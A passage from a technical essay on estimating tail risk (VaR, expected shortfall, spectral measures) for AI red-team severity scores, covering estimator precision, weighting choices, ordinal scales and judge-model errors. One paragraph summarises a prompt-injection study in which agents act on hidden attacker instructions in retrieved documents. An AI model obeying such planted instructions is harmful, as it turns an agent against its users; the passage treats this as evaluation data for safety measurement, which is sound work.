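Much of the difference for VaR probably comes from which ranked loss is used as the estimate. In the simulation, the average VaR estimate from 300 observations was 1.11 times the true value. Under an exact power law with α = 2.5, the third-worst of 300 losses has that same average, with a standard error of 0.31. The fourth-worst, which matches the definition of VaR used here, averages 0.96 times the true value, with a standard error of 0.22. With a tail count of 3, moving by one rank therefore changes the standard error by almost a third.

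For small samples, Danielsson and Zhou also propose estimating ES at 90% and multiplying it by 1.5 to obtain VaR at 99%, because estimates at less extreme levels use more observations and are more precise. With 300 observations and α = 2.5, this reduces the standard error from 0.33 to 0.19 and narrows the interval to 0.63–1.65, although the average estimate is 7% too low.

The constant 1.5, like the fixed multiple of VaR in the previous section, assumes that the whole tail has one shape. For the chatbot with the rare fault, VaR at 99% is 20.3. Multiplying its ES at 90% by 1.5 would give about 96 instead, because the fault alone adds about 50 to that ES.

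### Stock returns and the bootstrap

For real stocks the true VaR and ES are unknown, so Danielsson and Zhou estimated the errors with a block bootstrap. They drew random blocks of consecutive days from a period of a stock's daily returns and joined them into a new sample of the same length. They estimated VaR and ES from many such samples and measured how much the estimates varied. The data cover liquid US stocks from 1926 to 2014, and the results are again for the 99% level.

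| Days | Periods tested | VaR: standard error | VaR: 99% interval | ES: standard error | ES: 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 77,669 | 0.21 | 0.65 to 1.49 | 0.16 | 0.63 to 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 21,188 | 0.13 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 0.14 | 0.69 to 1.35 |
| 5,000 | 2,538 | 0.07 | 0.84 to 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.80 to 1.24 |

ES is slightly less precise than VaR with 1,000 or 5,000 days of data, as the theory predicts, but it looks clearly more precise with 300 days.

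The bootstrap is a more likely cause of the reversal than the stocks. A resample can't contain a loss worse than the worst one in the original data, and with 300 days only three losses make up the tail. Suppose these are 100, 79 and 69, which is typical spacing for α = 3. If VaR is the third-worst loss, its estimate is 69, and no resample can raise it above 100, or 1.45 times the estimate. ES is the average of the three, 83, so the same ceiling is only 1.21 times its estimate. Danielsson and Zhou report similar upper limits, 1.49 for VaR and 1.28 for ES.

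The ceiling therefore restricts ES more than VaR. It excludes losses much worse than any in the sample, and the possibility of such losses is what makes ES imprecise. In the simulations, where new samples could contain such losses, the upper limit for ES from 300 observations was 1.82 at α = 5 and 3.42 at α = 2.5. A red team that bootstraps a tail of three runs will get a misleadingly small error for ES.

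### ES at 97.5% compared with VaR at 99%

The comparisons so far have used the same level for both measures. Bank regulators, however, moved from VaR at 99% to ES at 97.5%. For a normal distribution these are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, and they remain close for heavy tails. In the 2015 version of their paper, Danielsson and Zhou show that ES at 97.5% is about 11% higher than VaR at 99% when α is 3, and about 4% higher when α is 5.

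At these levels ES has 2.5 times as many runs in its tail, 25 out of 1,000 instead of 10. Dividing the earlier ratio of relative variances by 2.5 gives

$$\frac{4(\alpha-1)}{5(\alpha-2)},$$

which equals 1 at α = 6. VaR is more precise for heavier tails than that, and ES for lighter ones. All of the tail indices that Danielsson and Zhou estimated for individual stocks are below 6. But the disadvantage of ES is now much smaller. At α = 3 the ratio is 1.6, compared with 4 at equal levels, so the standard error of ES is only 26% larger.

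In small simulated samples the gap is smaller still, and it can reverse.

| Observations | α | VaR at 99%: standard error | ES at 97.5%: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With 300 observations the break-even is near α = 3, and with 500 it is near 4. Bootstrapped stock returns gave similar results. The relative standard error of ES averaged 0.91 times that of VaR with 600 days, 0.96 times with 1,000 and 1.01 times with 5,000. The 600-day result deserves little weight, because the bootstrap built each sample from only three 200-day blocks.

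*Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2026) finds a clearer advantage for ES. Its results come from a million simulated samples of 250 independent losses for each of several distributions. The table shows the root mean squared error, which counts both bias and variation, and the average bias, each as a percentage of the true value. The ES figures are for the plain estimator, which averages the worst 2.5% of losses.

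| Distribution | Error, ES at 97.5% | Error, VaR at 99% | Bias, ES at 97.5% | Bias, VaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.6% | 10.9% | −1.4% | +3.4% |
| Student-t, α = 5 | 16.7% | 21.8% | −1.8% | +8.2% |
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 1/4 | 28.4% | 37.4% | −2.0% | +14.8% |
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 1/3 | 37.2% | 46.1% | −2.0% | +18.6% |

On this evidence, estimates of ES at 97.5% are more precise than estimates of VaR even when α is 3, although the large-sample formula implies the opposite. Aichele and colleagues say their results challenge the common view that ES estimates are noisier, but they warn against generalising from them.

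The choice of VaR estimator again explains much of the result. Their estimator takes a point about halfway between the second-worst and third-worst of 250 losses, which is far enough into the tail to overestimate VaR by 18.6% on average when ξ is 1/3. The same choice matters in the earlier simulations. Under an exact power law with α = 3 and 300 runs, ES at 97.5%, averaged over the worst seven runs, has a relative standard error of 0.25. For VaR at 99%, the relative standard error is also 0.25 if the analyst uses the third-worst run, but 0.18 with the fourth-worst. I would not conclude that ES is generally more precise at these levels, because the difference between the two measures is about as large as the effect of using the next higher or lower run to estimate VaR.

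A cautious regulator may care more about estimates that are too low than about errors in general. By that standard, VaR did better in the same simulations. For the Student-t distribution, 47% of the plain ES estimates were more than 5% too low, compared with 27% of the VaR estimates. Some of this difference comes from the upward bias of the VaR estimator, and an analyst could deliberately add such a bias to ES. Aichele and colleagues tested five other ES estimators, most of which give extra weight to the single worst loss. The most conservative gives it a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.16. For the Student-t distribution, this reduced the error due to underestimates from 11.4% to 8.7% but raised the overall error from 16.7% to 22.7%.

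Lowering the level from 99% to 97.5% is an easy way to make the ES estimate more precise, but it also gives the rarest harms less weight. In the chatbot example, the fault contributes 500 to ES at 99% and only 200 at 97.5%.

### Runs that are not independent

Banks often need the risk over ten days but have only daily data, so they add up the losses for days 1 to 10, then days 2 to 11, and so on. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten days. Danielsson and Zhou prove that for heavy-tailed losses, this overlap multiplies the variance of both the ES and VaR estimates by the number of days in each sum, compared with the same number of independent observations. The precision of ES relative to VaR stays the same, but 250 overlapping ten-day losses give only as much information as 25 independent ones. For normal losses, Aichele and colleagues put the equivalent number at about 57. More information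 is lost with heavy tails because one extreme day can dominate all ten sums that include it.

Overlap also biased the estimates downward. For normal losses, the bias of the plain ES estimate went from −1.4% to −6.7% and its overall error from 8.6% to 18.9%. For the generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/3, the bias went from −2.0% to −20.6%. The bias of VaR also fell, from +18.6% to −8.0%. Aichele and colleagues note that, except in the normal case, part of the change comes from the different shape of ten-day losses rather than from overlap.

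Red-team runs can overlap in a similar way. If testers write 50 attacks and generate 20 variants of each, the 1,000 runs may contain little more information about the tail than 50 runs would, and a standard error calculated with n = 1,000 will be too small.

### Error for a given number of runs

The next table applies the large-sample formulas to independent runs. Each entry is the standard error as a percentage of the true value.

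| Runs | VaR at 99%, exponential | ES at 99%, exponential | VaR at 99%, α = 3 | ES at 99%, α = 3 | ES at 97.5%, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 25% | 33% | 67% | 42% |
| 300 | 12% | 15% | 19% | 38% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 8% | 11% | 21% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 9% | 6% |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the 99% tail of 100 runs contains a single run. An exact calculation for α = 3 gives 28% for VaR and 61% for ES.

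For a power law, the relative error depends only on the number of runs in the tail, so 1,000 runs at the 95% level give the same precision as 5,000 at 99%. At α = 3, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 11 tail runs for VaR and about 44 for ES. At the 99% level, that means about 1,100 runs in total for VaR and 4,400 for ES.

*SHARP* used 901 prompts, so its 95% tail contained 45. If its risk scores had a tail index of 3, each model's ES estimate would have a standard error of about 10%, which is more than the 8% gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models answered the same prompts, so some of the error may cancel in the comparison, but a gap of that size is still weak evidence that one model has the worse tail.

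## Spectral risk measures: choosing how to weight the tail

ES doesn't reflect how severity is spread within the tail, so its ranking of two models can depend on the level. Suppose model C has 990 runs with severity 0 and 10 with severity 50, while model D has 995 with severity 0 and 5 with severity 90. ES at 99% is 50 for C and 45 for D. At 99.5% it is 50 for C and 90 for D, but it uses only five of each model's 1,000 runs. A spectral risk measure can draw on more runs and still give the worst ones extra weight.

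### Conditions on the weights

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles:

$$M_\varphi=\int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u\,du.$$

The function φ(u) sets the weight on the quantile at level u. Acerbi (2001) proves in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent if and only if the weights are never negative, sum to one, and never fall as outcomes get worse.

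Each condition prevents a particular error. If some quantile had a negative weight, a more harmful system could get a lower figure. If the weights summed to 1.2, adding 10 units of harm to every run would raise the figure by 12.

If a worse month ever got less weight than a milder one, the figure for two systems together could exceed the sum of their separate figures. Suppose a chatbot causes harm of 10 in January and a coding agent causes harm of 10 in February, with no other harm in the quarter. The worst month has weight $w_1$ and the second-worst has weight $w_2$. Each system alone has a figure of $10w_1$, and the two together have $10(w_1+w_2)$. Subadditivity requires the combined figure to be no larger than the sum, so $10(w_1+w_2)\le 20w_1$, which holds only if $w_2\le w_1$.

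ES meets the conditions because it gives a weight of 1/(1−p) to every level above p and zero to every level below. VaR does not, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones.

Some methods for language models use a looser definition. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) filter a model's responses so that a weighted average of quantiles of human harm ratings stays below a target. The user chooses the weights, which only have to be non-negative and sum to one. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023), a framework for choosing prompts, has the same two requirements. Both methods therefore allow VaR, and the risk measure a user chooses need not be coherent.

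*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) proves that every spectral measure is also a weighted average of ES at different levels. If one model's ES is no higher than another's at every level, it is therefore at least as safe under every spectral measure. The choice of weights can change the ranking of two models only if ES ranks them differently at different levels, as it does for models C and D.

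### Exponential weights

A common choice is

$$\varphi(u)=\frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda(1-u)}}{1-e^{-\lambda}},$$

where a higher coefficient λ moves weight towards the worst runs. Integrating over the worst share s of runs gives their share of the weight:

$$W(s)=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda s}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

About 63% of the weight falls in the worst 1/λ of runs, which is the worst 20% for λ = 5, 4% for λ = 25 and 1% for λ = 100.

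| λ | Weight in worst 20% | Weight in worst 5% | Weight in worst 1% | Effective observations in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 22% | 5% | 395 |
| 25 | 99% | 71% | 22% | 80 |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 63% | 20 |

The effective number of observations measures how widely an average spreads its weight. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights on the individual runs, so an equally weighted average of 20 runs has an effective number of 20. For ES, it is the tail count n(1−p). For exponential weights, it is approximately n divided by the integral of φ², or about 2n/λ. With λ = 100, this is about 0.02n, the same as for ES at 98%.

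This number says little about the standard error, because the worst scores vary most from sample to sample and also get the most weight. Chen and colleagues give the large-sample variance for any smooth set of weights:

$$\frac{1}{n}\iint \varphi(F(r))\,\varphi(F(s))\,\big[F(\min(r,s))-F(r)F(s)\big]\,dr\,ds.$$

Here F(r) is the probability that severity is at most r. (The sum that they print for computing this from a sample omits the gaps between neighbouring scores, so it gives the same answer for any data. An analyst should evaluate the integral instead.)

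With λ = 100 and 1,000 runs, the spectral measure for exponentially distributed severity with a mean of 10 is 51.8, with a standard error of 3.7. ES at the 98.5% level has the same value and a standard error of 3.6. For a power law with α = 3, the relative standard error is 21% for the spectral measure and 18% for the ES with the same value. The spectral measure therefore needs about a third more runs for equal precision, even though its effective number of runs is higher (20 compared with 14).

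### Models A to D

Model A's 60 failures all have severity 10, so its figure is 10 × W(6%). Model B's figure is the sum of 100 × W(1%) for its ten runs at severity 100 and 10 × (W(4%) − W(1%)) for its thirty runs at severity 10.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 5 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| λ = 25 | 7.8 | 26.2 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| λ = 100 | 10.0 | 66.7 | 31.6 | 35.4 |
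| ES at 99% | 10 | 100 | 50 | 45 |

Model A is safer than model B at every λ, because its ES is no higher than B's at any level. Raising λ widens the gap from a factor of 2.4 to 6.7.

The ranking of models C and D depends on the coefficient λ. Model D has the higher figure when 90 × W(0.5%) exceeds 50 × W(1%), which is true for λ above about 45. Given the same runs, an evaluator who prefers λ = 25 would choose model D, and one who prefers λ = 100 would choose model C.

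### Precision in simulated samples

Dowd and Cotter compared the precision of VaR, ES and exponential spectral measures in samples of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 losses. They drew 10,000 samples of each size from a normal distribution, a skewed variant of it, and a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 5. The table shows standard errors and 90% intervals for samples of 250 losses, relative to the average estimate. Dowd and Cotter report the Student-t errors as multiples of the normal ones, and the table shows them converted to percentages.

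| Measure | Normal: standard error | Normal: 90% interval | Student-t: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 95% | 8.2% | 0.87 to 1.14 | 10.9% |
| VaR at 99% | 10.0% | 0.85 to 1.17 | 17.6% |
| ES at 95% | 7.6% | 0.88 to 1.13 | 13.0% |
| ES at 99% | 10.3% | 0.84 to 1.18 | 22.6% |
| Spectral, λ = 5 | 7.7% | 0.87 to 1.13 | 10.3% |
| Spectral, λ = 25 | 7.3% | 0.88 to 1.12 | 13.6% |
| Spectral, λ = 100 | 9.5% | 0.85 to 1.16 | 21.7% |

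For normal losses, VaR, ES and spectral measures are about equally precise. The spectral measure with λ = 100 behaves much like ES at 99%. With 2,000 normal losses, its standard error is 3.4%, compared with 3.8% for ES and 3.6% for VaR at 99%. As with ES, heavier tails make spectral measures less precise, especially at high λ.

Dowd and Cotter, like Danielsson and Zhou, advise against relying on the standard error alone, because estimates from samples of this size are not normally distributed.

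Skewed losses raised the standard errors by 9% to 16%. For VaR at 95% and 250 losses, the interval runs from 0.87 to 1.14 without skewness and from 0.85 to 1.15 with it, which is about 13% wider and in line with the rise in the standard error. Dowd and Cotter conclude that skewness had a negligible effect on the width of the intervals, but they compare the endpoints in their table, which moved by only about 2%.

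Their spectral estimates are also too high. With λ = 100 and 250 normal losses, the average estimate is 2.96. The same two economists calculate the exact value as 2.51 in a companion paper, Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function*. The likely cause is that the weights did not sum to one. Evaluating φ at i/n for each of the n losses and dividing by n gives weights that sum to

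$$\frac{\lambda/n}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}},$$

which is 1.21 for λ = 100 and n = 250. Another of their results fits this explanation. Adding 5 to every loss should add 5 to the estimate, but their standard errors imply that it added about 6.1. The relative errors in the table remain valid, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the estimate and its standard error in the same proportion.

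### Coherent estimators

Acerbi avoids this problem by dividing each weight by their sum, and he shows that the result is coherent for a sample of any size. In *Coherent estimation of risk measures*, Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2025) generalise the idea by applying the coherence axioms directly to the estimator, the calculation that turns n scores into one figure. A coherent estimator must satisfy the axioms for every sample of n scores, whatever distribution the scores came from.

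They prove that if such an estimator doesn't depend on the order in which the runs are listed, it must be the largest of one or more weighted averages of the sorted scores, each with weights that meet Acerbi's conditions. A single set of weights is enough if, whenever two harms rank the runs in the same order, the estimate for their sum also equals the sum of their estimates. For a spectral measure, each run's weight is the integral of φ over that run's interval of levels, which has length 1/n. With λ = 100 and 250 runs, the three worst runs get 33%, 22% and 15% of the weight.

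Some common estimators fail the test. One fits a normal curve to the scores and calculates ES from the sample mean and standard deviation. For two runs with severities 0 and 1, it estimates the 99% ES as 2.4. If the milder run worsens from 0 to 1, the standard deviation drops to zero and the estimate falls to 1.

Some of the ES estimators described earlier give the worst loss extra weight, which can also break coherence. In three of the six ES estimators that Aichele and colleagues compare, the weights sum to between 1.08 and 1.17.

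A coherent estimator can make a similar allowance by shifting weight to the worst loss while keeping the total weight fixed. One of the six estimators raises the worst loss's weight from 0.16 to 0.24 and lowers the weights of milder losses to match. For Student-t losses with a tail index of 5, this raises the root mean squared error from 16.7% to 19.9% and changes the average bias from −1.8% to +3.6%.

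The reweighted estimator does better than the plain one when someone uses the estimated ES as a safety margin, as a bank does when it sets capital aside. Aichele and colleagues subtract the estimated ES from a new loss and calculate the ES of what remains, which would be zero if the estimate were always correct. The remaining risk is 6.7% of the true ES for the plain estimator and 2.7% for the reweighted one.

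A coherent estimate can still be inaccurate. The worst score and the mean of all the scores are both coherent estimators. If a red team with 100 runs sets λ = 100, its estimate is coherent, but 63% of the weight falls on the worst run.

### Who should set the coefficient

Acerbi finds no natural choice of weights on financial grounds and leaves the decision to the investor's attitude to risk. This is reasonable for investors, who bear their own losses, but a developer who sets λ for an AI system is mostly weighing harm to other people, who have no reason to accept the developer's appetite for risk.

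Economists' measurements of people's risk aversion cannot be used to set λ. In their companion paper, Dowd and Cotter start from the exponential utility function $-e^{-ax}$, where a is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, and use the same coefficient in the weights. But a has units because the utility function applies to amounts of money, whereas λ has none because φ applies to ranks.

Their other example derives the weights $c(1-u)^{c-1}$ from a power utility function with relative risk aversion c. The worst share s of runs gets a share $s^c$ of the total weight. Raising c lowers that share, so a user who is supposedly more risk-averse gets a lower risk figure. For normal losses, the figure falls from 0.70 at c = 0.5 to 0.10 at c = 0.9. (They also report that the figure rises with c for c below about 0.11, but the formula for the share rules this out, so the rise is probably a numerical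 error.) These weights meet all of Acerbi's conditions, so the conditions do not guarantee that a higher coefficient of risk aversion puts more weight on the worst runs.

Extra weight on the worst runs needs to be justified by the harm itself. If severity is the number of people injured and λ = 100, an injury in the worst run counts 2.7 times as much as one at the 99% level and about 150 times as much as one at the 95% level. Large incidents may well be disproportionately bad, for instance because they overwhelm hospitals or cause irreversible damage, but that is a reason to give them higher severity scores. Raising their weight as well would count the same reason twice.

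Weighting runs by rank also makes how much one injury counts depend on unrelated runs. With λ = 100, a run of severity 10 contributes 0.17 on average to model A's figure but 0.12 to model B's, because model B has ten worse runs. The same objection applies to ES, since a run can drop out of the tail when other runs get worse.

The case for rising weights is stronger when the same people face the whole range of outcomes than when the score adds up harm to different people. People who face the whole range may reasonably accept more frequent minor harm in exchange for a smaller chance of disaster, and the coefficient could then reflect their preferences.

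Either way, the developer under evaluation should not choose λ, and nobody should choose it after seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer of model D could pick λ = 25, the developer of model C could pick λ = 100, and each could claim to have the safer model. A regulator could prevent this by consulting the people exposed to the risk and then fixing λ before testing.

Few of those people could say whether they prefer a λ of 25 or 100. In *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*, van Beesten (2024) translates λ into the level at which ES equals the spectral measure for a given tail shape. For λ = 100, his formula gives 98.0% if severity is uniform, 98.5% if it is exponential and 98.6% if it follows a power law with α = 3. For λ = 25, the levels are 92.0%, 93.9% and 94.6%.

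A regulator could also work in reverse, deciding which ES level is appropriate for each of several tail shapes and then looking for weights that match. Van Beesten shows that the regulator cannot choose these levels independently, because the equivalent level never falls as the tail gets heavier. Exponential weights are even more restrictive because they have only one coefficient, so choosing the level for one tail shape fixes the levels for all the others.

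## What the severity scale must mean for each measure

Model B's ES of 26 at the 95% level is correct only if a score of 100 is ten times as bad as a score of 10, but its VaR of 0 does not depend on that assumption. VaR is the score of one run in a sorted list, so it needs only an ordinal scale, which ranks outcomes from milder to worse. ES and spectral measures average the scores of several runs, so they need a cardinal scale, where the distances between scores are also meaningful. Most red-team rubrics define their grades in words, which establish the order of the grades but not the distances between them.

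### Order and distance

Suppose an analyst replaces every score s with g(s), where g is any increasing function. The runs stay in the same order, so the same run marks the quantile:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(g(S)) = g(\mathrm{VaR}_p(S)).$$

Rescaling the severity scores with g doesn't change which model has the lower VaR. ES rankings are guaranteed to stay the same only if g is a straight line, which changes only the units or the zero point. Any other rescaling can reverse them, including the logarithmic one that Abhishek and colleagues apply to their harm scores.

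Suppose a rubric runs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (catastrophic), and a red team makes 1,000 runs with each of two models. Model E has 900 runs that score 1, 90 that score 3 and 10 that score 5. Model F has 900 runs that score 1 and 100 that score 4.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 95% | 3 | 4 |
| ES at 95%, top grade recorded as 5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| ES at 95%, top grade recorded as 50 | 12.4 | 4 |

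If the top grade is 5, model E's ES is (10 × 5 + 40 × 3)/50 = 3.4, and model E looks safer than model F. But a catastrophe may be much more than one step worse than a 4. If the evaluator records it as 50, model E's ES rises to 12.4 and model F looks safer. Model E has the lower VaR in both cases.

The evaluator doesn't need an exact value for the top grade. The two ES figures are equal when the top grade is set to 8, which makes the gap between the top two grades four times the gap between 3 and 4. The evaluator only has to decide whether the true gap is larger or smaller than that. Similarly, model B has a higher ES than model A at 95% as long as its worst runs are more than twice as bad as a score of 10, so the assumed factor of ten could be much smaller without changing the ranking.

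Sometimes the distances between grades don't affect which model has the higher ES. An evaluator can sort each model's worst k runs by severity and compare them in pairs, worst with worst, second-worst with second-worst, and so on. If one model's run is at least as bad in every pair, its ES is at least as high however the grades are numbered. If each model has the worse run in some pair, the ranking depends on the numbering.

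*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports data that pass this test. Its scale grades an AI agent by the worst action it takes after reading a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Grades run from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of escalating harmful actions), depending on whether an action was reversible, reached other people or gave someone new access. GPT-4o mini was tested in 50 episodes without a defence and 50 with "spotlighting", which marks off retrieved text with delimiters. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the worst five episodes were one L6 and four L4s without it, and two L6s, one L5 and two L4s with it. ES at 90% is therefore higher with the defence under any numbering that increases from L4 to L6, while VaR at 90% is L4 in both cases. The difference in ES comes from two episodes and could easily be chance.

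VaR still requires the severity levels to be in the right order, and people can dispute even the order. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, inviting an outsider to a calendar event (L4) counts as worse than permanently deleting one of the user's own files (L3).

An ordinal scale also weakens the case for ES. Subadditivity concerns sums of harms, and ordinal grades cannot be added. Second-order dominance depends on the numbers assigned to the grades, although first-order dominance does not. The remaining argument for ES is that VaR does not depend on how severe the runs beyond the quantile are, but an evaluator can report the number of runs in each higher grade alongside VaR.

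Some rubrics assign distances between severity levels without defending them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, contains a rubric with anchors at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, where a minor inconvenience scores 25 and permanent data loss scores 100. In an average of these scores, four minor inconveniences count as much as one permanent data loss.

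### Scales with few grades

VaR can be less stable than Expected Shortfall on a coarse severity scale. Model A scores 10 in 6% of runs and 0 in the rest. In a new sample of 1,000 runs, the expected number of failures is 60, with a standard deviation of 7.5. VaR at 95% is 10 if there are more than 50 failures and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 in about one sample in ten.

ES barely changes across those samples. It is 10 with at least 50 failures and 9 with 45. The standard error at this level is about 3.0 for VaR and 0.3 for ES.

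The density-based variance formula cannot give these standard errors. An analyst could smooth the scores to create a density, but the answer would then depend on the amount of smoothing. A count works better. The VaR estimate is at or below grade g exactly when no more than n(1−p) runs score above g, so

$$P\big(\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_p \le g\big)=P\big(N_g\le n(1-p)\big),$$

where $N_g$ is the number of runs above g and has a binomial distribution. VaR is unstable when the true share of runs above some grade is close to 1−p, as it is for model A at 95%. At 99%, model A's VaR would drop to 0 only in a sample with 10 or fewer failures, which practically never happens.

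Merging severity grades can reverse two models' ES ranking, but it can at most make them tie on VaR. If the rubric for models E and F combined its top two grades, the runs that might make model E more dangerous would get the same grade as model F's ordinary failures.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, shows that changing the number of severity grades can greatly change how models rank. Judges scored the factual errors of 21 open-weight models from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, and Wang ranked the models by how quickly the number of errors fell as severity rose. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16. Like ES, this rate depends on the distances between the top grades, although it is a different measure from both ES and VaR, and factual errors are not harms.

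Adding grades helps only if judges can tell them apart. In Wang's pilot study, a human rater reliably distinguished six of the nine levels. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares human and model ratings on three scales across six benchmarks, and finds that they agree most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. A rubric that judges apply consistently may therefore have too few grades for a reliable ES.

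### Top grades that cover too much

*XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) grades answers to 3,840 prompts about extremism on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 4. Level 4 covers recruitment, logistical support and direct planning of attacks, so a recruitment post and a workable attack plan get the same score. If 2% of a model's answers were at level 4, ES at 99% would be 4 in virtually every sample, with a standard error near zero, however dangerous those answers were.

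The same problem arises when only part of the tail reaches the top grade. Suppose that true severity has a power-law tail with α = 1.5 and a VaR of 10 at the 99% level, so ES is 30. A judge who records every severity above 20 as 20 produces scores with an ES of

$$10+\int_{10}^{20}\Big(\frac{s}{10}\Big)^{-1.5}ds\approx 15.9.$$

| 99% level, 1,000 runs | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, with or without the cap | 10 | 2.1 |
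| ES without the cap | 30 | infinite |
| ES with the cap | 15.9 | 2.2 |

The rubric's maximum score removes nearly half of ES and makes the remaining estimate look precise, with a relative standard error of 14%, compared with 21% for VaR. That precision would be real if harm had a maximum, but the rubric's limit is no evidence that it does.

Incident databases have the same limitation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates severity from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and 10 are rated 5. VaR and ES are therefore both 5 at every level above about 99.3%, whether those ten incidents cost thousands or billions.

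One remedy is to use the rubric only to identify the worst runs, then have a panel estimate the harm of each in people injured or money lost. With 1,000 runs, ES at 99% depends only on the worst ten, so the panel would have few to assess.

### Errors by the judge

If a judge gives the top score T to a harmless run, that run enters the tail and displaces the run with the lowest score there, $s_k$. ES rises by $(T-s_k)/k$, or by $T/k$ if the displaced run scored 0.

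If the judge wrongly gives one of model B's harmless runs a 100, ES at 95% rises by 100/50 = 2, from 26 to 28, and VaR stays at 0. The same mistake on model A raises ES at 99% from 10 to 19, because the tail has only ten runs, and VaR stays at 10. VaR can also be more sensitive to such a mistake than ES. At 99%, one false 100 raises model B's VaR from 10 to 100, while its ES stays at 100.

When severe runs are rare, giving harmless runs the top score is a bigger threat than missing severe ones, because the judge has many more harmless runs to misgrade. Model B has 960 harmless runs and 10 severe ones. If the judge scores 1% of the harmless runs as 100, ES at 95% rises from 26 to about 45. If it scores two of the ten severe runs as 0, ES falls only to 22.

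Small studies suggest that false high grades are common. Wang compared judge models with a human expert on 100 answers. The reported error rates imply that the judges scored 11 answers at 2.5 or higher and that the expert agreed on only two of them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician checked 20 facts from clinical notes. Two models had jointly graded seven of them as critical, but the clinician agreed on three and put the other four one grade lower. An error of one grade changes ES only slightly if the top grade is given a value of 5, but greatly if it is given a value of 50.

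Judges can also miss the worst cases while doing well on average. Owiredu-Ashley asked three models to grade 188 episodes, and they matched a rule-based scorer on 86% to 97% of them. Yet all three graded every true L6 as L4. With each level counted as one point, this error would lower ES at 90% in the spotlighting comparison from 4.4 to 4.0 without the defence and from 5.0 to 4.2 with it, assuming the judges graded the L5 correctly.

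Other judges score too harshly or too leniently across the whole scale. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 potentially harmful responses, and the judge model scored them 18.4 points higher on average. A constant gap would raise VaR and ES by the same amount without changing any ranking. But this gap narrowed for the most harmful responses, so the judge understated the difference between moderate and severe ones, which distorts ES. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the experts', so VaR could also be taken from the wrong run.

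The direction of the error depends on the judge. *StereoTales* (2026) finds that Gemini and Gemma models rated the harmfulness of stereotypes up to about one point lower than people did, while several OpenAI models matched the human ratings closely or slightly exceeded them. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, three judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, and another did the opposite. The difference between two tail figures from different judges may therefore reflect the judges more than the models.

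Overall agreement is a poor guide here because agreement on the many ordinary cases can hide disagreement on the few that make up the tail. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the same responses in six languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.09, because nearly every response got the same verdict.

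Agreement also varies with the kind of harm. Three judges in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) graded the severity of medical risks in 1,200 responses. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71 for statements about dosage but 0.31 for overconfident assertions. If a red team pools such categories, many of the runs in the tail may come from the category with the least reliable grades.

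Validation studies often don't test the upper grades separately. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for mental-health counselling, uses a model to score severity from 1 to 5. It validated the scores by counting everything from 2 upwards as harmful and comparing the result with experts' verdicts. This comparison can't show whether a 5 is worse than a 3, because both count as harmful. The model found more than 90% of the responses that the experts considered harmful, but agreement beyond chance was only fair.

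Some apparent judge error is disagreement about harm. *PluriHarms* (Li et al., 2026) finds that people's traits, such as education and experience of toxicity, help explain why they rate the same prompt differently. More careful grading won't remove that variation, so an evaluator has to decide whose ratings define the scale.

### Measures designed for ordinal severity

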